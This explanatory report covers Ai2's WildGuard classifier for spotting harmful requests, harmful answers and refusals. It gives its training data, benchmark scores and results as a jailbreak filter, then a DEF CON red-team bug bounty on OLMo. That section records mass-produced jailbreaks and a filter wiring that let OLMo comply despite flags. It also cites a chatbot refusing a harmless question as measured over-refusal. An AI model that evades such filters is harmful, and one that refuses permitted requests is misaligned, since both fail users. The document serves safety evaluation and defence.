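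Leaving harmful answers out of the dataset doesn't entirely remove the risk either. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) paired 10,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak with harmful answers written by an uncensored open model. The answers served as examples of what a safe model should avoid, but someone else could use the same pairs to train a model to comply.

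## WildGuard: a tool for detecting harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals

WildGuard, the companion to WildJailbreak in Ai2's toolkit, checks a chat model's input and output. It does not change the model, as training on WildJailbreak does.

### The three decisions

WildGuard takes a user's request and a chatbot's answer and decides whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. It can also judge a request alone. In *WildGuard*, Han, Rao and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers can't measure over-refusal without a separate refusal label, which most earlier tools lacked.

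In one of their training examples, a user asks, "How do I cut through the noise to find the truth?", and the chatbot declines because the question might be about getting round protected information. The request and the answer are both harmless, but a useful answer would get the same two labels. Only the refusal label distinguishes the refusal from a useful answer, so a developer needs it to count how often a chatbot turns down harmless requests.

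### How the team built it

WildGuard is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B-v0.3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Other base models did almost as well, which suggests that the training data matters more. That data is part of WildGuardMix, a set of about 92,000 labelled examples, of which 86,759 are for training:

| Source of training examples | Number |
|---|---|
| Synthetic requests with answers | 35,642 |
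| Synthetic requests alone | 36,237 |
| Hard cases for refusal detection | 3,501 |
| Requests from older, human-written safety datasets | 9,491 |
| Requests from logs of real chatbot use | 1,888 |

The synthetic requests came from GPT-4 and the WildTeaming method, as in WildJailbreak. The team then sent requests to several language models, adding an instruction to either comply or refuse. GPT-4 labelled the results, and the team re-sorted any answer that didn't match its instruction. In a check of 500 items, GPT-4's labels matched the majority view of human raters 92% of the time for harmful requests and 95% for refusals, but only 82% for harmful answers.

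The team based the hard cases on the mistakes of an early version. Most of the answers it misjudged were helpful ones with a warning or caveat, which can look like the start of a refusal, so the team had GPT-4 write more of them.

The harmful requests cover 13 risk categories in four groups: privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. WildGuard outputs whether a request is harmful, but not which category it belongs to.

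For the test set, WildGuardTest, three people independently labelled each of 1,725 request-answer pairs on all three questions. Han and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if raters agree no more than by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.72 for refusals, 0.55 for harmful requests and 0.50 for harmful answers. A majority vote settled each label, and the team dropped items on which no two raters agreed. They also rechecked items where GPT-4 disagreed with the human label. Any resulting label changes would tend to favour GPT-4, and also WildGuard, which learned largely from GPT-4's labels.

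### Results on each task

The paper reports its results as F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that the classifier flags).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In an invented example, 20 of 100 requests are harmful, and a classifier flags 25 requests, 15 of them harmful. Its precision is 15/25 = 60%, its recall is 15/20 = 75%, and its F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 = 66.7%. It labels 85 of the 100 requests correctly, but a classifier that flagged nothing would label 80 correctly and have an F1 of 0.

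The main results compare WildGuard with GPT-4 and with Llama Guard 2, an open classifier from Meta:

| Task and test | WildGuard | Llama Guard 2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, five public tests | 86.1 | 77.0 | 84.6 |
| Harmful requests, WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 70.9 | 87.9 |
| Adversarial requests only, WildGuardTest | 85.5 | 46.1 | 81.6 |
| Harmful answers, four public tests | 82.4 | 73.0 | 82.0 |
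| Harmful answers, WildGuardTest | 75.4 | 66.5 | 77.3 |
| Refusals, answers to XSTest questions | 92.8 | 64.1 | 98.1 |
| Refusals, WildGuardTest | 88.6 | 53.8 | 92.4 |

WildGuard outperformed Llama Guard 2 in every comparison, by a very large margin on adversarial requests, and did about as well as GPT-4. This was useful in 2024 because anyone could run WildGuard on their own hardware, while OpenAI charged for each GPT-4 query and could change the model at any time.

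The comparison on refusals is unfair to Llama Guard 2, which has no refusal label. The team counted an answer as a refusal whenever Llama Guard 2 classified it as safe, so a helpful answer to a harmless question also counted as a refusal. On harmful requests alone, where this shortcut makes more sense, Llama Guard 2 scored 82.2, against 94.0 for WildGuard and 93.9 for GPT-4. LibrAI's open model is a better comparison because it is trained to detect refusals. It scored 70.1 on the whole of WildGuardTest, while a simple search for typical refusal phrases scored 66.3. WildGuard scored 18.5 points higher than the LibrAI model, a relative improvement of 26.4%, which is the figure in the paper's abstract.

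Several of these tests are also not fully independent of WildGuard's training data. WildGuardTest comes from the same process as most of that data. The team designed many of the hard cases around mistakes on XSTest-style questions, then used answers to XSTest as a test. The training data also includes requests from the training part of the Aegis dataset, and the test part is one of the five public tests of harmful requests. Without Aegis, WildGuard's average lead over GPT-4 on those tests falls from 1.5 points to 0.6.

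The team also retrained WildGuard without each source of data in turn. Leaving out the synthetic adversarial examples lowered F1 on adversarial requests from 85.5 to 77.1. The logs of real chatbot use supply only about 2% of the training examples, but the synthetic data evidently missed something about how people write, because leaving out the logs lowered the score on ToxicChat, a test made up of real users' requests, by 10.3 points.

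Training one model on all three tasks helped most with detecting harmful answers on the public tests, where its F1 was 82.4, compared with 76.4 for a model trained on that task alone. The other differences were at most 1.5 points, and two of them favoured the single-task models.

### WildGuard as a filter

Han and colleagues then put WildGuard around a version of Tulu 2 that had not trained on WildJailbreak. Whenever WildGuard found the request or the answer harmful, the system replaced the answer with a refusal. They tried it on the WildJailbreak test set, and did the same with other open classifiers:

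| Filter | Attack success rate | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 53.1% | 0.8% |
| MD-Judge | 25.7% | 4.4% |
| Aegis-Guard, stricter version | 12.4% | 16.0% |
| WildGuard | 2.4% | 0.4% |

Filtering works about as well as training the chat model on WildJailbreak, which gave an attack success rate of 2.3% and a refusal rate of 1.2%. Combining the two lowered attack success to 0.7% but raised refusals to 1.7%. A filter is therefore a reasonable substitute when developers can't retrain their model, and it is also useful alongside retraining.

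But these conditions favoured WildGuard. The WildTeaming method produced both the jailbreaks in this test and the adversarial requests in WildGuard's training data. The list of requests was again fixed, and the test didn't cover long conversations, other languages or everyday requests. A single refusal among 250 benign requests is consistent with a true refusal rate of up to about 2%. The authors warn that WildGuard will sometimes let harmful text through.

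### WildGuard since 2024

WildGuard has changed little since its release. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded no change to its code between 2 December 2024 and September 2025. Newer classifiers score higher at detecting harmful answers, with a best F1 of 79.5 on WildGuardTest, about four points above WildGuard's, according to Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results. For harmful requests, WildGuard's 88.9 is still the best score under one Wizwand heading, though another entry that appears to use the same requests reaches 90.5.

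Its performance also varies a great deal from test to test. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which presents a rival classifier, used *WildGuard* as a baseline and reported scores for it ranging from 43.1 to 92.6.

WildGuard has particular trouble with requests unlike its training data. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested classifiers on cases based on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. WildGuard averaged an F1 of 0.566, well ahead of Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail (0.283) and the first Llama Guard (0.130). This average may overstate WildGuard's ability, because on six of the test's 27 parts it scored within 0.002 of 0.667, which is what a classifier that flags everything would score if half the items were harmful. If those parts are evenly balanced, WildGuard may have flagged nearly everything in them.

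The evidence on long conversations is harder to interpret. *MUSE* (2026), a paper on a safety-testing platform, used WildGuard to check the verdicts of a much newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.2. The two agreed on 98.3% of answers to single requests but only 78% of answers from longer conversations. Most of this drop is weak evidence about WildGuard, because nearly all the single-request answers fell into one class and chance alone would have produced about 95% agreement on them. Kappa, which corrects for chance, fell only from 0.65 to 0.53. Many of the disputed answers were partly compliant ones presented as fiction or role-play, which WildGuard tended to classify as harmful. Agreement with human labels on 140 answers from the longer conversations was lower still, with a kappa of 0.44. WildGuard was also given the attacker's underlying goal in plain words each time, so the experiment didn't test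 whether it can work out that goal from a long conversation.

WildGuard's performance in other languages is an open question, since the 2024 paper's main results include no scores by language. An operator serving users in several languages would have to test it in each of them first.

Researchers now seem to value the data more than the classifier. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) trains a new classifier on WildGuardMix, and *UniGuard* (2026) includes WildGuardTest among its standard benchmarks for both requests and answers. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) takes 6,939 of its benchmark's 32,460 examples from WildGuardMix, its second-largest source. Several language models relabelled the benchmark's examples and people settled disputes, which was sensible given how often the original raters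 disagreed.

People can still use the classifier. Mozilla.ai supports it in a software library, which rejects text if it can't read the classifier's verdict on harm, according to the library's *WildGuard* page. Ai2's *Model Card for WildGuard* gives the licence as Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use, but the access form asks users to agree to use the model for research.

### The OLMo bug bounty

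Hackers tested WildGuard in August 2024 at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas, where they looked for flaws in OLMo, Ai2's open language model. The event, Generative Red Team 2, was a bug bounty, in which outsiders earn money for reporting faults. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes what the organisers learned. The paper gives Rao's affiliation as Ai2, which suggests that Rao had a post there in 2024, but it doesn't specify Rao's part in the work.

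WildGuard was part of the tested system, and the vast majority of reports concerned its filtering of harmful content. But the organisers had connected it to OLMo in a way that weakened it. When WildGuard flagged something, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, and OLMo could still comply. In the 2024 filter test, a flag always led to a refusal. The judges discovered the difference only while processing reports, and the participants didn't know about it. The bounty therefore can't show how well WildGuard works when every flag leads to a refusal.

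Participants had to report "flaws", meaning behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and limits. Security researchers usually report individual vulnerabilities, but McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024), in *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards*, argue that this doesn't suit language models. Even a model that correctly refuses 99% of requests for toxic text can produce billions of toxic answers, and a separate report on each would be useless. McGregor and colleagues also asked whether WildGuard could replace human moderators of English-language social media in South Africa, which can't be determined from benchmark scores. The organisers therefore wrote a new model card (a document describing a model) that included OLMo's intended uses. They deliberately made its claims too ambitious, to give hackers something to disprove.

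AI Village, which hosted the event, set out the judging criteria in its *Rubric*. Judges considered whether a report showed a violation of the model card, whether published tests already covered the case, and whether the evidence was sound. Staff from Ai2 and the UL Research Institutes, a non-profit safety organisation, judged the reports by hand. They sent most back at the first check, usually because the report showed one example of a known type of failure rather than a systematic problem. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains that if a system behaves properly 99% of the time, a tester needs only about 100 attempts on average to find a failure.

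After half a day, the judges raised the reward for a systematic flaw to $500 and added a $50 award for a single good example. They paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks, and then stopped giving the $50 award for jailbreaks because participants could mass-produce them. One security engineer found these rules frustrating but then gathered systematic evidence and earned $2,350. McGregor and colleagues believe the engineer would have given up without the small early payments.

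The 495 participants submitted 200 reports. McGregor and colleagues put the total paid at $7,400, while DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* gives $7,850, shared among 48 people. Neither gives the number of accepted reports, but the payments set a rough upper limit on the number of $500 bounties. Using the larger total, the 47 people other than the engineer shared $5,500. If each earned at least one bounty of their own, at most seven of those bounties were for $500. Adding the engineer's two brings the maximum to nine, fewer than one for every twenty reports submitted.

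In one successful report, a policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The organisers changed the model card to exclude this use. They argue that responsible users are now much less likely to repeat past incidents in which lawyers filed court documents citing cases a chatbot had made up. This seems optimistic, because the model still gave the same answers, other Ai2 documentation had already ruled out legal advice, and a lawyer who trusts a chatbot's citations may well not read its model card. The reports also included jailbreaks that Ai2 had not accounted for, which the authors expected to help with later versions of OLMo and WildGuard.

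McGregor and colleagues recommend that developers state what a model is for and document the whole system, including its filters, since a small change in how the parts connect can make it unsafe. They say developers should pay mainly for evidence of systematic flaws and offer limited rewards for single examples. Developers who lack the expertise to judge reports in a field should consider ruling out use in that field and training the model to refuse it. McGregor and colleagues also call for legal protection for independent testers and a public database of flaws. The feature they most wanted to add to the reporting software was a way for participants to label the model's answers by hand.

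Co-author Avijit Ghosh argued for a database in an interview with Goldman (2024), in *World's biggest hacker fest spotlights AI's soaring importance*. He said that someone who finds a flaw in a small company's model has nowhere to disclose it publicly except Twitter. But a public record could also help attackers before the developer fixes the flaw, and the paper leaves open what to publish and when.

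Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology sent observers, and its *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) calls the focus on process and rigour a step in the right direction, but notes that what counts as a failure is often subjective. The organisers later became more critical of the event. AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* says developers found the format of the findings hard to use at scale. The organisers had also assumed that the tests behind OLMo's model card were accurate, but found that faulty tests could give false assurance about a model's behaviour. For the next event, they planned to pay people to find errors in the tests themselves.
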